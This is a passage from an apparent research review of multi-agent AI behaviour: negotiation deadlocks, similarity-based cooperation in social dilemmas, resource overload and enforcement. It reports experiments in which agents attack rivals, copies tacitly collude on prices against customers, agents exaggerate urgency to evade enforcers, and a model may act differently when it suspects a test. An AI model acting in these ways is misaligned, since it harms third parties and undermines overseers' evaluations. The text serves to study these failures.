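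When both agents had instructions to bargain aggressively, they agreed in only 6.67 per cent of cases if the two groups had equally dense traffic, and in 35 per cent if they did not. Both percentages come from small samples. There were only 15 negotiations with equal traffic, so 6.67 per cent is a single agreement, and two more would have raised the rate to 20 per cent. Both sides always ran on the same model, so the study did not test whether equally capable agents agree less often than unequal ones.

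The deadlock is still surprising, because an equal split seems the obvious answer when the traffic is equal. If the agents failed to agree, the rules divided the road in proportion to traffic, so each side got half anyway. But each round of delay cut the value of a deal by 10 per cent, so half the road was worth only about 0.33 after a deadlock, compared with 0.5 for an immediate agreement. Both sides would have gained by splitting the road at once, which makes the deadlock a bargaining failure in the strict sense. However, an agent that knew about the fallback and didn't mind waiting would have had little reason to give way.

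The agents' instructions mattered far more than the traffic. Each row below covers 135 negotiations.

| Instructions | Negotiations that ended in agreement |
|---|---|
| Both sides aggressive | 31.85% |
| Only the human drivers' agent fair | 54.81% |
| Only the autonomous vehicles' agent fair | 83.70% |
| Both sides fair | 99.26% |

This fits the theory of preferences, which predicts that agents that care about the other side settle more easily. It is unclear why it mattered which agent was fair. The wording of the instructions may be part of the reason. When only the human drivers' agent was fair, its rival was told to press on even if this harmed human drivers. In the opposite case, the aggressive agent was told only to reduce the other side's share.

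When both agents were fair, they used nearly the whole road in only 73 per cent of negotiations, because they sometimes both claimed too little. Facts about traffic could also make a fair agent more demanding. When only the human drivers' agent was fair, removing these facts raised the agreement rate from 55 to 70 per cent. With them, the agent had argued that people react slowly and need more space, so it took fairness to mean dividing the road according to need. As Torges warned, two agents can both sincerely want a fair division and still make incompatible demands.

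### Skill and the division of gains

A principal may care more about how good a deal is than about whether its agent reaches one. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes research in which buyers with weaker agents paid about 2 per cent more in retail price negotiations than buyers whose agents matched the seller's. The difference is small on one purchase, but a company that negotiates thousands of contracts would have a strong reason to get a better agent. So would its rivals, and the advantage would disappear once they had all upgraded.

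More capable models don't always get a bigger share, however. When Liang and Xu paired the best models from different companies, Alibaba's kept only 27 per cent of the gains when selling, though it was highly capable by other measures. When models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer's share averaged 40 per cent for OpenAI's models, 50 per cent for Google's and 70 per cent for Alibaba's. Tendencies acquired in training can apparently affect a model's share as much as skill does.

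Some agents also fail to serve their own side. In one of Stanford HAI's examples, a buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone, and the agent agreed to pay $900 because this was less than the usual price of $1,000. A count of successful negotiations would include this one. Agents that are too eager to settle may rarely fight, but their principals will soon want agents that hold out for better terms, and those are the most likely to fail to reach a deal.

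### What artificial set-ups can show

All these results depend on conditions that the researchers chose. The backend experiment gave three agents contradictory orders and told none of them about the others. A sensible company would try to prevent this, so the share of episodes that ended in force is not a reliable estimate of how often real agents will fight. The experiment does show that contradictory orders can be enough to start a fight, even when the instructions contain no malice and the models are identical.

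Comparisons between models are more reliable than the rates themselves because every model faced the same situation. Even these comparisons may not carry over to real use if a model behaves better when it suspects a test. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was somewhat more likely than many recent Claude models to consider that it might be in a test. In Anthropic's main safety tests, suppressing this suspicion did not dramatically change the model's behaviour. That is mildly reassuring about the truces, but those tests did not measure how agents treat rivals.

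Erdogan and colleagues also matched four of their models against one another, to check whether copies of one model were a special case. All six pairings still did worse in the auction when the agents knew each other's exact values and costs, by between 5 and 15 percentage points, so at least this failure isn't limited to copies of one model.

Agents will take instructions from many people, some of whom badly want to win. A competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology came closer to these conditions by inviting people to write the instructions. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran more than 180,000 negotiations between the resulting agents and found that principles from research on human negotiators still mattered. According to MIT Sloan, the entrants came from more than 40 countries, and their agents also used tactics new to bargaining between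 agents. *PieArena* (2026) used negotiation cases from business schools and included 167 sessions between people for comparison. Its best agents performed at about the level of MBA students.

Agents have traded real goods in at least one trial. Erdogan and colleagues report that in December 2025, about seventy people, including Anthropic employees, let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for a week. The agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total, and the owners then handed over the items. But an agent in a marketplace can walk away and look for another buyer, an option that two agents needing the same server don't have.

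The negotiation experiments also leave out much of what makes conflict dangerous. Deals take effect as soon as the agents make them, so nobody can break a promise, and an agent that dislikes an offer can't damage its rival. The 98.9 per cent agreement rate therefore shows that agents can find a deal when all they can do is talk. The Claude agents could both talk and attack, and they attacked first. Running the same dispute with and without the means to attack would show how much of the difference comes from having those means. Making some of the damage permanent would show whether Mythos 5 still attacks before it makes peace.

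## Whether agents cooperate when they know they are alike

The three Claude instances in the backend experiment began fighting before they knew anything about one another, so their later truces do not show whether copies treat each other differently from strangers. To test this, researchers need to change what an agent knows about the other player while keeping the dispute the same. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 come close, but they use simple games instead of real disputes.

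### Telling agents how similar they are

Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. The prompt said that the score measured how alike the two agents were in the way they reason and reach conclusions. It added that each agent was trying to maximise its own points and that the other agent could see the score too. The payoffs, with A's points first, were:

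| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

When the prompt did not mention similarity, eight of the nine models defected almost every time. The exception was GPT-4o, an older model that chose more or less at random whatever the similarity score. Six of the others (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) always defected at a score of 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent. Each reached full cooperation at a score between 60 and 80 per cent.

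Whether that is the right place to switch depends on what the score means. Suppose a score of *s* means that B makes the same choice as A with probability *s* and the opposite choice otherwise. The threshold of 5/7 for the earlier payoffs came from the same reading. A then expects 2*s* points from cooperating and *s* + 3(1 − *s*) = 3 − 2*s* from defecting, so cooperating is better when *s* is above 75 per cent.

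But B might copy A's choice with probability *s* and otherwise do what it would have done anyway, which is probably to defect. A then expects 2*s* from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so the threshold is only 50 per cent. The threshold is the same if B would otherwise have cooperated. At a score of 60, an agent should cooperate on this reading and defect on the other.

The six models switched at roughly the scores these calculations suggest, and their written reasoning often contained the same arithmetic. Most of the models that did the calculation assumed that a player who didn't copy them would defect. But Claude Haiku 4.5, at a score of 80, once compared 1.6 points from cooperating with 1.4 from defecting, which are the figures for a player who does the opposite when not copying.

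Knowing that the other player is similar can also lead a model to defect. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every similarity score, including 100. It reasoned that defecting is better whatever the other player does, and that a player who thinks the same way will see this and defect too. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a score of 80, but its cooperation fell to zero at higher scores. In one answer at 100 per cent, it gave GPT-5.4 mini's argument, which is the reasoning of causal decision theory.

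### Signs of reasoning and signs of suggestion

The models responded to changes in the payoffs as they should have if they were calculating. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 does not change the threshold, and the models acted much as before. Making cooperation more valuable to the other player lowered the threshold to 20 per cent in one version and 10 per cent in another. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B then began to cooperate almost fully at scores of between 10 and 30 per cent. With a high reasoning setting, Gemini also switched abruptly at 50 per cent in the original game, which matches the second calculation.

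Kundu and colleagues had another model sort the reasons the players gave. Maximising one's own points was an important reason for every model at every score. The argument that similar players will probably choose alike became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96 per cent of answers. Most answers showed no concern for the players' combined points. These explanations may not reflect what caused the models' choices, but together with how the models responded to payoffs, they suggest that many models cooperated out of calculated self-interest.

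In other results, the models seem to have responded more to suggestion. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when the prompt said only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. When the researchers described the players as 20 per cent different instead of 80 per cent similar, Gemma stopped cooperating unless the difference was zero, and Claude Haiku 4.5 defected throughout. The two descriptions contain the same information, so a model that was only doing the arithmetic would have responded to both in the same way.

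The most worrying test varied the source of the score. The researchers told the models that it measured agreement on one of ten tasks, which ranged from moral dilemmas to coin tosses. Two players whose coin tosses match have learned nothing about how either will act in a dispute. Only DeepSeek and Gemma seemed to account for this, and even so, DeepSeek cooperated about 25 per cent of the time and Gemma about 67 per cent when the supposed coin or die results matched perfectly. People make a similar mistake when they are more helpful to a stranger who shares their birthday.

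An agent that cooperates because of a meaningless score is easy to exploit. If a rival persuades A that the two are alike, whether or not they are, and then defects, A gets 0 points and the rival gets 3.

Kundu and colleagues also computed scores from the models' real behaviour on four sets of questions, then had five models play each other using these scores. Mutual defection gives an average of 1 point and full cooperation gives 2. The models averaged 1.73 with scores based on agreement about moral questions. They averaged only 1.02 with scores based on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard academic questions, because their answers differed so much that they nearly always defected.

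The researchers then let the models judge their own similarity by reading each other's answers and explanations. For the exam questions, the average rose to 1.62, although the models' answers were no more alike than before. The models apparently took a familiar style of reasoning as a sign of a similar mind. This mistake helped them in these games because both sides tended to make it, though it would hurt a model whose opponent writes like it but acts differently.

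### More than two players

In a three-player version, each player could keep 1 point or put it into a common pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.5 and divided it equally, so each contributed point returned only half a point to the player who gave it. Gemini still contributed at high rates once the score reached 60 per cent, but Claude Haiku 4.5 never contributed. DeepSeek and Gemma contributed at most 42 per cent of the time, and Gemma contributed only when the score was 100 per cent.

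Kundu and colleagues suggest that cooperation is harder in larger groups because full agreement is less likely. If each of the other two players copies A with probability one half, both do so only a quarter of the time. But A can benefit even if only one of them copies it. A loses half a point by contributing and gains half a point from each player who follows, so at 50 per cent it breaks even on average, just as in the two-player game. The models therefore cooperated less than their own best calculation would justify. Either they made a mistake about partial agreement, or they were relying partly on a familiar two-player argument.

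The similarity scores also affected play in games where the players do best by acting differently. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each prefers to go straight while the other swerves, but both do very badly if neither swerves. Gemma usually swerved, as did most of the models. But when told that the similarity was 0, it always went straight, apparently reasoning that a completely different player would do the opposite and swerve. Two copies of Gemma that were both falsely told this would reason identically and crash.

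### Telling agents that they share a model

Copies in a real deployment are more likely to know which model the others run on than to have a numerical score. Sinishaw and colleagues tested 13 models in one-round games without communication, telling each only that its counterparts ran on the same model. They instructed each instance to maximise its own reward. On their scale, the best joint outcome was 1, the worst was −1, and the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium was 0. In a symmetric Nash equilibrium, all the players follow the same strategy and none can gain by changing only its own.

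The results depended heavily on whether the players had to make the same choice. In games that reward joint effort, such as the Stag Hunt, where two hunters can catch a stag only together, Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B scored between 0.7 and 0.9. In games that reward different choices, Gemma 3 12B and several other small models scored below −0.5 because they kept picking the same option as their copies, the same problem described earlier with the single server slot.

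The two commercial models in the study, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did much better. Gemini reached the best joint outcome in five of the seven types of two-player game. In games where the players must differ, coin flips alone would usually leave a pair near 0, so the copies probably used some difference between them, such as their positions as Player 1 and Player 2. Capable copies may therefore avoid the failure seen in small ones, although Sinishaw and colleagues caution that they could not separate the effect of ability from other differences in how the hosted models ran.

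Success with one partner did not carry over to teams. The researchers left the two commercial models out of the team games because of the cost. Most of the 11 open-weight models scored below 0 in half of the game types when two teams with a total of four to six agents chose between two actions. With three actions, nearly all scored below 0 in nearly every type.

These results do not show that knowing about the shared model caused the good scores. The study had no comparison group of agents that lacked this information, and such agents may also both choose the stag because it gives the highest payoff. The Prisoner's Dilemma offers slightly better evidence. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60 there, well above the 0 for mutual defection, whereas Kundu and colleagues found that recent models almost always defect when similarity is not mentioned. But the two studies used different models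 and prompts, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Models that think they face themselves

*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) included a comparison group. Models played 20 rounds of a game in which each player received 10 points per round and could put any number of them into a common pool. In the two-player version, the researchers multiplied the pool by 1.6 and split it equally. For each point contributed, the contributor lost 0.2 points overall and the other player gained 0.8. In a single round, a selfish player should therefore contribute if it thinks the other is at least 25 per cent likely to follow its choice.

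GPT-4o played against Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played against Qwen3 235B. In some games, the researchers told each model that it was playing "another AI agent". In others, they falsely named the model itself as the opponent, telling GPT-4o, for example, that it was playing GPT-4o. This let them change what a model believed about its opponent without changing the opponent. They also told the models either to put collective welfare first or to maximise their own points, or gave them neither instruction.

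In a second study, the researchers reworded the prompts, stopped reminding the models each round whom they were playing, and no longer asked for reasoning. The table shows how much seeing its own name changed a model's average contribution per round, in points out of 10.

| Model | Both told to value collective welfare: first study | Same, second study | Both told to be selfish: first study | Same, second study |
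|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | −0.47 | +2.98 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | −0.26 | +3.25 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +0.35 | +1.96 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.83 | −0.08 | +2.64 | −0.63 |

Reasoning about similarity would predict the increases among selfish models in the first study. The decreases among models that valued collective welfare are harder to explain, since a player with that goal has even more reason to contribute if its partner will do the same. Most of the effect also disappeared with the new wording. The largest average change across all combinations of instructions fell from about 4.2 points to 1.3.

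The frequent reminders in the first study may have caused some of the effect by making the models suspicious. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes commented on them and once complained about "the SEVENTH reminder". Neither study included games in which the prompt named a different model, so naming any model might have caused the change.

In a third study, four real copies of each model played together. With instructions to value collective welfare, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to about 2.5 points more when it was told that it faced itself, the reverse of the earlier result. With selfish instructions, Qwen3 also contributed up to 2.5 points more, but Llama 4 contributed less. GPT-4o showed no significant change. Long and Teplica found significant effects in 7 of the 12 comparisons. Telling a model that it faces itself can clearly change what it does, but the direction is hard to predict from this evidence.

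### Self-play and cross-play

Copies may also cooperate without knowing that they are copies. Researchers can check this by comparing self-play, in which a model plays against copies of itself, with cross-play against other models. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games and had 16 of them play against both copies of themselves and one another. The prompts described the opponent only as another player and used neutral letters in place of words like "cooperate".

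Most of these 16 models cooperated with copies at least about as much as with other models. Reciprocity could explain this even if the models didn't recognize their copies. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, cooperated 68.5 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 5.1 per cent of the time after its opponent had defected. A model like this does well with a partner that starts by cooperating and then reciprocates, as a copy does.

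Copies of an uncooperative model have no such advantage. GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated, so two copies of it would mostly defect from the start. Its overall cooperation rate was 1.5 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 71.5 per cent. The two rates are not fully comparable, because Opus 4.6 played only against fixed strategies such as tit for tat, while GPT-5 Nano also played other models. But GPT-5 Nano defected so consistently that its rate would probably have been similar against different opponents.

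The developer was the best predictor of how much a model cooperated, ahead of its size or reasoning ability, and newer versions could behave very differently from older ones. Cooperation rates for OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3 per cent with GPT-4o mini to 1.5 per cent with GPT-5 Nano, while those for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent. A company that replaced all its agents with a newer model could therefore turn a cooperative group into an uncooperative one, even though its agents were copies of one another before and after the change.

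Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, found an even sharper contrast in tests of four older open-weight models. They used the 5, 3, 1 and 0 payoffs from the start of this account and had pairs play 50 rounds. When the models had to answer without reasoning first, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B cooperated with their copies every time. Llama-3-8B, the smallest, defected against its copies almost every time.

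The three larger models also cooperated fully with one another, so they gave no special treatment to copies of themselves. When any of them played Llama-3-8B, however, both players defected in nearly every round, because the small model defected, the larger one defected in response, and neither returned to cooperation. One uncooperative participant could cause the same breakdown in a market or on a shared server, and tests that only match a model with itself would not reveal this risk.

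Copies can also all stop cooperating at the same time. In Affonso's games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54 per cent of the time in round nine and never in the tenth and last round, when its opponent could no longer retaliate. Two copies that follow this rule would both defect in the last round. Anthropic observed copies of Claude all defecting in the same round. When every copy defects, none can exploit another in that round, but the whole group loses the benefits of cooperation at once. Cooperation among varied agents might have broken down more gradually, giving people time to notice.

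### Where the cooperation comes from

Trained habit explains much of the cooperation in self-play. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos showed that the models in their game were responding largely to the word "Cooperate". Renaming the two actions "Circle" and "Square", with the payoffs unchanged, reduced the three larger models' cooperation from 100 per cent to between 36 and 52 per cent. Their cooperation was between 0 and 39 per cent in six other games with neutral labels and the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

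The researchers also examined the successive layers through which three of the networks process a prompt, and found a strong bias towards cooperation in the late layers of each. Llama-3-8B's final layer mostly reversed this bias, which may be why the model defected. The researchers could raise its probability of cooperating from 0 to 92.5 per cent by adjusting a single component of its internal activity. The bias was present before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so developers may not have introduced it deliberately.

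Newer models' habit of cooperating must depend on more than this one word, since Affonso's prompts used neutral letters and some models still cooperated most of the time. Those models had no information about whether the players were alike, so reasoning about similarity cannot be the main reason they cooperated.

The similarity scores provide the best evidence for such reasoning, because models that defected without a score cooperated when given one, and they adjusted to the payoffs. But the prompt helped considerably by supplying the score, explaining what it meant and presenting it as a twist in the game. An agent in a dispute over a server would have to notice for itself that its rival is a copy, judge whether the two would choose alike, and decide that this matters. The mirror experiments, which gave only a name, came closer to that situation and produced no consistent effect.

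Reasoning about similarity may become more common as models improve. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models tended to favour evidential decision theory more. They also cite Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026), who found that cooperation depended on whether models expected the other player to reach the same conclusion, not on whether it was the same model. Both findings suggest that a future agent might cooperate with copies in matching situations and with different models that reason as it does. Neither finding is a reason for the agent to cooperate with a copy whose task leads that copy to a different decision.

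Current AI agents can be rivals even when they are copies of the same model. Copies of a cooperative model usually cooperate with each other, but so do different cooperative models, and copies of GPT-5 Nano or Llama-3-8B cooperate poorly. How a developer trains a model to treat any partner seems to matter more than whether the partner is a copy.

### Cooperation at other people's expense

Some of the cooperation in these experiments would be unwelcome outside them. In one of Kundu and colleagues' games, two sellers each choose a price from $2 to $5. If they choose the same price, each earns that amount. If they choose different prices, both sell at the lower one. The seller who chose it earns $2 more than that price, and the other earns $2 less. Two independent sellers would keep undercutting each other until both charged $2.

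Suppose each seller expects the other to copy its price changes with probability *b*. A seller that cuts its price from $5 to $4 earns 4 if the other follows and 6 if not, an average of 6 − 2*b*. If *b* is above one half, this is less than 5, so both keep charging $5. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly responded to similarity here as they had in the Prisoner's Dilemma, except that DeepSeek undercut at a similarity score of 100. The researchers count the high price as cooperation because both sellers gain, but any customers would pay more than twice as much.

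Copies can reach a similar result without a similarity score or a private channel, as the sellers in Anthropic's pricing game did through a public listings board. They had the same costs, information and way of thinking, so each could arrive at the others' price without an agreement. Competition authorities usually look for messages between firms, but in such cases there may be none.

Kundu and colleagues therefore warn against using similarity to promote cooperation without safeguards for the people it could harm. Telling two agents that they are alike might help them share a server, but it might also lead them to raise prices if they represent competing shops. A developer could tell agents they are alike only in disputes where everyone affected has a representative, although agents that already recognise one another's style would not need to be told.

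## How the number of agents and the scarcity of resources change the outcome

Most of the disputes so far had two or three parties, but a platform may run thousands of agents. With that many agents, some pair may be fighting nearly all the time, even if any given pair almost never fights.

A group of 100 agents contains 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 pairs. If every pair has one dispute, and each dispute independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of ending without an agreement, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999<sup>4,950</sup>, or about 99.3 per cent, and the average number of failures is about five. Ten agents form only 45 pairs, so their chance of at least one failure is about 4.4 per cent.

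Conflicts can be rarer but larger when agents share weights. Suppose the 100 agents are copies that reason so much alike that either every pair settles or none does. The chance of any failure drops to 0.1 per cent, but when one pair fails, all 4,950 do, so the average number of failures is still about five.

Whether copies or independent agents are worse depends on how damage grows with the number of failures. A platform may be able to restart five crashed jobs but not five thousand. If damage grows with the square of the number of failures, the expected damage from the copies is more than 800 times that from the independent agents. But if a single failure would be a catastrophe, the copies are far safer, because they fail one time in a thousand, while at least one independent agent fails almost every time. Developers can also learn from small failures, whereas a group that fails all at once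 may run for years without a warning.

Real groups lie between these extremes. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different contexts and will not all be Claudes. Most pairs of agents on a large platform never meet, so the number of disputes depends on how much the agents share.

In Anthropic's game-building experiment, a smaller fraction of the agents' proposed code changes made it into the common version as groups grew from 10 to 80 agents. The fraction fell steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, these two models proposed 876 and 980 changes and completed few of them, often because the changes clashed. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of theirs, mainly because their agents stayed out of one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still completed their changes.

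### Hold-outs and free-riders

An agreement that needs every agent's consent gets harder to reach as the group grows. If each agent accepts a proposal with probability 0.95, independently of the others, a group of ten reaches agreement 60 per cent of the time and a group of 100 does so 0.6 per cent of the time.

Agents may also refuse a deal on purpose to get a higher price. Suppose ten agents each control one machine, and an eleventh has a job that needs all ten at once. The job is worth 100 units and each machine is worth 4 to its holder, so a deal would create a gain of 60. If the buyer pays the holders one by one, the first nine machines are useless without the tenth, so the last holder can demand nearly 100. Every holder would therefore like to sign last, and a buyer that foresees this may never start. The deal is also impossible if any two holders insist on 60 units each, because together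 they demand more than the job is worth.

The buyer could instead offer every holder 7 units on condition that all ten accept. A holder that refuses then gives up a gain of 3, and it can expect nothing in return if it believes the buyer will not make a better offer later. Spare capacity also helps, because if any ten of twelve machines will do, no single holder can block the job.

A free-rider lets the agreement go ahead but leaves the others to make the contributions. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) studied this with a four-player version of the common-pool game described earlier. Each player gets 20 tokens per round, and every token in the pool returns 0.4 tokens to each player. If all four contribute everything, each ends the round with 32. If one player keeps its 20 tokens while the others contribute all of theirs, it ends with 44 and the others end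 with 24 each.

Two players can handle free riding with tit for tat, but with four players, retaliation also hurts those who contributed. If A withholds its 20 tokens because D contributed nothing, B and C lose 8 tokens each and may withhold their own contributions in response.

Directly fining the free-rider avoids that problem, and it works well between people. When human players could pay to punish one another, their contributions in the final round rose by about 12 tokens. Giving language-model agents the same option slightly lowered their contributions, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, at every model size tested. Punishment also benefits the group at the punisher's expense, so agents have a reason to leave it to others.

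### What third parties can enforce

A platform's owner can punish defectors on behalf of all the agents, like the outside enforcer in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the token game, a fine of more than 0.6 tokens for each token kept back would be enough to deter agents from keeping tokens. The owner can also make a deal binding on everyone once most agents accept it, which removes the hold-out's veto. But a majority can then force a bad deal on an agent with a good reason to refuse, such as one whose machine is worth 30 to it rather than 4.

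Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, tested enforcement on pairs of agents that each had a security incident to resolve. Each agent's instructions assigned it only its own incident, but the software let it alter the other's too. Kanchi tried two enforcers: a fixed program that compared every action with the assignments, and a language model that judged each action before it took effect. Both blocked all the interference. In 14 or 15 of 40 episodes without enforcement, the rival missed a deadline it could have met. With either enforcer, this happened in at most one. However, an agent could exaggerate the urgency of its own incident to get ahead of its rival. Neither enforcer detected this kind of harm, which is harder to check for than whether an agent altered something assigned to another.

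Penalising harmful actions afterwards may work less well than blocking them. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten agents competed for approval on a simulated platform that sometimes removed harmful posts. Agents chose harmful content 63.3 per cent of the time after a removal and 34.5 per cent after a round without one. The agents that posted the most harmful content would also have had the most posts removed, so this difference does not show that removals made agents behave worse. But the penalties did not deter them, even though nine of the ten would have scored higher without their harmful posts.

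### Overload without a dispute

Agents can also get in each other's way when none of them objects to the others having a place. Suppose ten agents share a system with five places, and each has a 50 per cent chance of trying to get in each round. If they flip separate coins, more than five try in 38 per cent of rounds, with an average excess of 1.6 agents in those rounds. If they are copies that all follow the same coin flip, all ten try in half of the rounds, which is five too many, and none try in the other half, which leaves every place empty.

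A formula in Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, covers the cases in between. If *N* agents each try with probability *p*, and the correlation between any two of them is *ρ*, the variance of the number that try is

*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*].

Suppose 1,000 agents each choose with 50 per cent probability to seek one of 500 places. If their choices are independent, the standard deviation of the number seeking a place is about 16, or 3 per cent of capacity. A correlation of only 0.1 between their choices raises it to 159, or 32 per cent. Independent choices largely cancel out in a large group, but correlated ones do not, so a small correlation that hardly matters between two agents can matter a great deal among a thousand.

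In Anthropic's job queue, the agents held back less than half of the time. The run with 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs had more than 20,000 requests per accepted job. This may not have taken many agents, since 22 programs that each poll 30 times a second would send about 2.4 million requests in an hour. Anthropic does not report how many agents there were or how many jobs the system could have handled, so it is unclear how much work the polling prevented. A queue that served jobs in order of arrival and ignored repeated requests would have removed the reason to poll.

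### Whether more capable agents cause more overload

Two studies from George Washington University in early 2026 report that more sophisticated agents can make overload worse. In Mori and Johnson's experiments, three or four agents each chose in every round whether to ask for a unit of a resource when only one or two units were available. An agent won a point if it asked and there was enough for everyone who asked, or if it did not ask and there was not enough. Otherwise it lost a point. The agents could not communicate, but they saw how many had asked in recent rounds.

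With four agents and two units, groups of GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the system in 72.5 per cent of rounds. Groups of smaller models (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) did so in 53.8 per cent, and agents that flipped coins would have done so in 31.25 per cent.

The gap between large and small models is weak evidence about the effect of capability because, as Mori and Johnson acknowledge, the runs also differed in other ways, including the personalities that the prompts gave the agents. Personality strongly affected the results. When three agents on large models shared one unit, they overloaded it in 89 per cent of rounds if they were all prompted to be optimists and in 25 per cent if they were all prompted to be cautious. Agents that each asked for the unit at random a third of the time would have overloaded it in 26 per cent of rounds.

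The 72.5 per cent figure also seems inconsistent with another of their results. Four agents can overload two units only if at least three of them ask, so agents must on average have taken part in an overload in at least 54 per cent of rounds. But when they sorted the agents by behaviour, 19 of the 20 agents in the four-agent runs with large models fell into a group that averaged 21 per cent. If both figures come from the same runs, at least one must be wrong.

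*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studied seven agents competing for between one and six places. Their models were much smaller, with 124 to 410 million parameters. Each model received the recent numbers of requests and predicted the next one, and outside software converted that prediction into the probability that the agent would request a place. Some agents tended to act on their model's prediction and others to do the opposite. In the more sophisticated groups, agents could also adjust this tendency over time, and in the most sophisticated group they formed factions.

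The results depended on the ratio of places to agents. Below about one half, the sophisticated groups overloaded the system more often than the simplest agents did. Well above one half, they hardly ever overloaded it. Johnson found the same crossover with 11 and 15 agents. This seems to be because the group with factions kept asking for three or four places however many there were, which is too many when there are two but not when there are five.

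Johnson's simplest agents were weighted coin flips rather than less intelligent models. Each asked for a place with a probability equal to the number of places divided by the number of agents, so their average demand matched the number of places. The study shows that a well-chosen random rule can beat language models when places are scarce, but not that a more intelligent model does worse than a less intelligent one.

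Johnson also reports that some individuals profit while the group fails. When there was room for only one agent, the system was overloaded in 91.5 per cent of rounds, yet agents of one type won 84 per cent of the time. Staying away from an overloaded system also counted as a win. Requests for the resource could succeed in at most 8.5 per cent of rounds, so nearly all of these agents' wins came from going without it.

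### Learning to hold back

Agents can do better when they are able to respond to one another. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested agents running on Gemini Pro in a Cournot game, a standard model of firms that choose how much to produce. The game also describes a shared server that slows down as agents use it more. In one version, each unit an agent uses is worth 15 minus the total that all agents use. If two agents each consider only their own payoff, each uses 5 units and gets 25 points. If both hold back to 3.75 units, each gets 28.1 points.

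The two Gemini agents both started with a resource use of 5. One lowered its use in the second round, the other followed two rounds later, and both reached 3.75 by the fifth. When the researchers made one agent overuse the resource, the other retaliated, then cooperated again once its partner had limited its use. Cooperation broke down near the end of the game, as it had for Gemini 3 Pro in Affonso's games.

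Selfish behaviour does more damage when there are more agents. Two selfish agents in this game still get 89 per cent of the points they could have earned by cooperating, but ten get only 33 per cent, because each ignores the slowdown it imposes on nine others. Larger groups also found it harder to cooperate unless each agent could see what every other agent did. When they saw only the total use, they behaved erratically, although the total is all an agent needs to calculate its payoff. Yao and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents care about fairness. Another possible reason is that a total does not show who overused the resource, so the agents don't know whom to punish. A platform could solve this by publishing each agent's use.

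In the other game that Yao and colleagues tested, agents bid for shares of a resource and pay what they bid. The prompt gave the agents a lot of help in cooperating. It explained that they would all gain if every bid fell by the same factor, and it advised them to signal, match low bids and punish high ones. Agents told to think only of the current round played selfishly. The gains from cooperating also came entirely from the seller. When two agents both cut their bids from 0.5 to 0.1, each still gets half of the resource and its profit rises from 0.5 to 0.9, while the seller receives 0.8 less.

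### Whether the agents form tribes

Both George Washington University studies describe the agents as forming tribes, but nothing in Mori and Johnson's experiment gave an agent a reason to favour its own tribe. The tribes in that study are groups of agents with similar statistics, such as how often they asked and how often they went without. A program sorted the agents into three tribes, a number the researchers had chosen. Two agents could belong to the same tribe without ever having played in the same game. The tribes also partly reflect the prompts, since 73 per cent of the optimists landed in the tribe that asked most often and 58 per cent of the cautious agents in the one that asked least.

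Johnson's tribes affect behaviour only because the software made agents with similar tendencies group together and switch groups if they did badly. Tribes reduced overload when places were scarce. With two places, adding tribes cut the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points, apparently because two opposing blocs of three cause overload less often than seven agents that all move together.

*When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that belonging to a group can set agents against outsiders. In the study, 50 agents wrote papers for a simulated conference with limited places and reviewed one another's work. Ten of the agents belonged to two rings of five and had instructions to maximise their ring's acceptances. Ring members running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took 75 to 80 per cent of their opportunities to mark down outsiders' papers, compared with 12 to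 20 per cent for agents outside the rings.

This is partly calculation, because a place taken from an outsider may go to an ally. But when Li and colleagues told the members to count only their own papers, they still marked down outsiders 39 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for the others. The difference was smaller for agents on Qwen3.7-Flash, at 26 against 15 per cent. These results suggest that telling agents who their allies are can make them more hostile to everybody else. They do not show that agents divide into hostile groups unprompted, because the researchers drew the rings.

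### How relative scoring rewards harm

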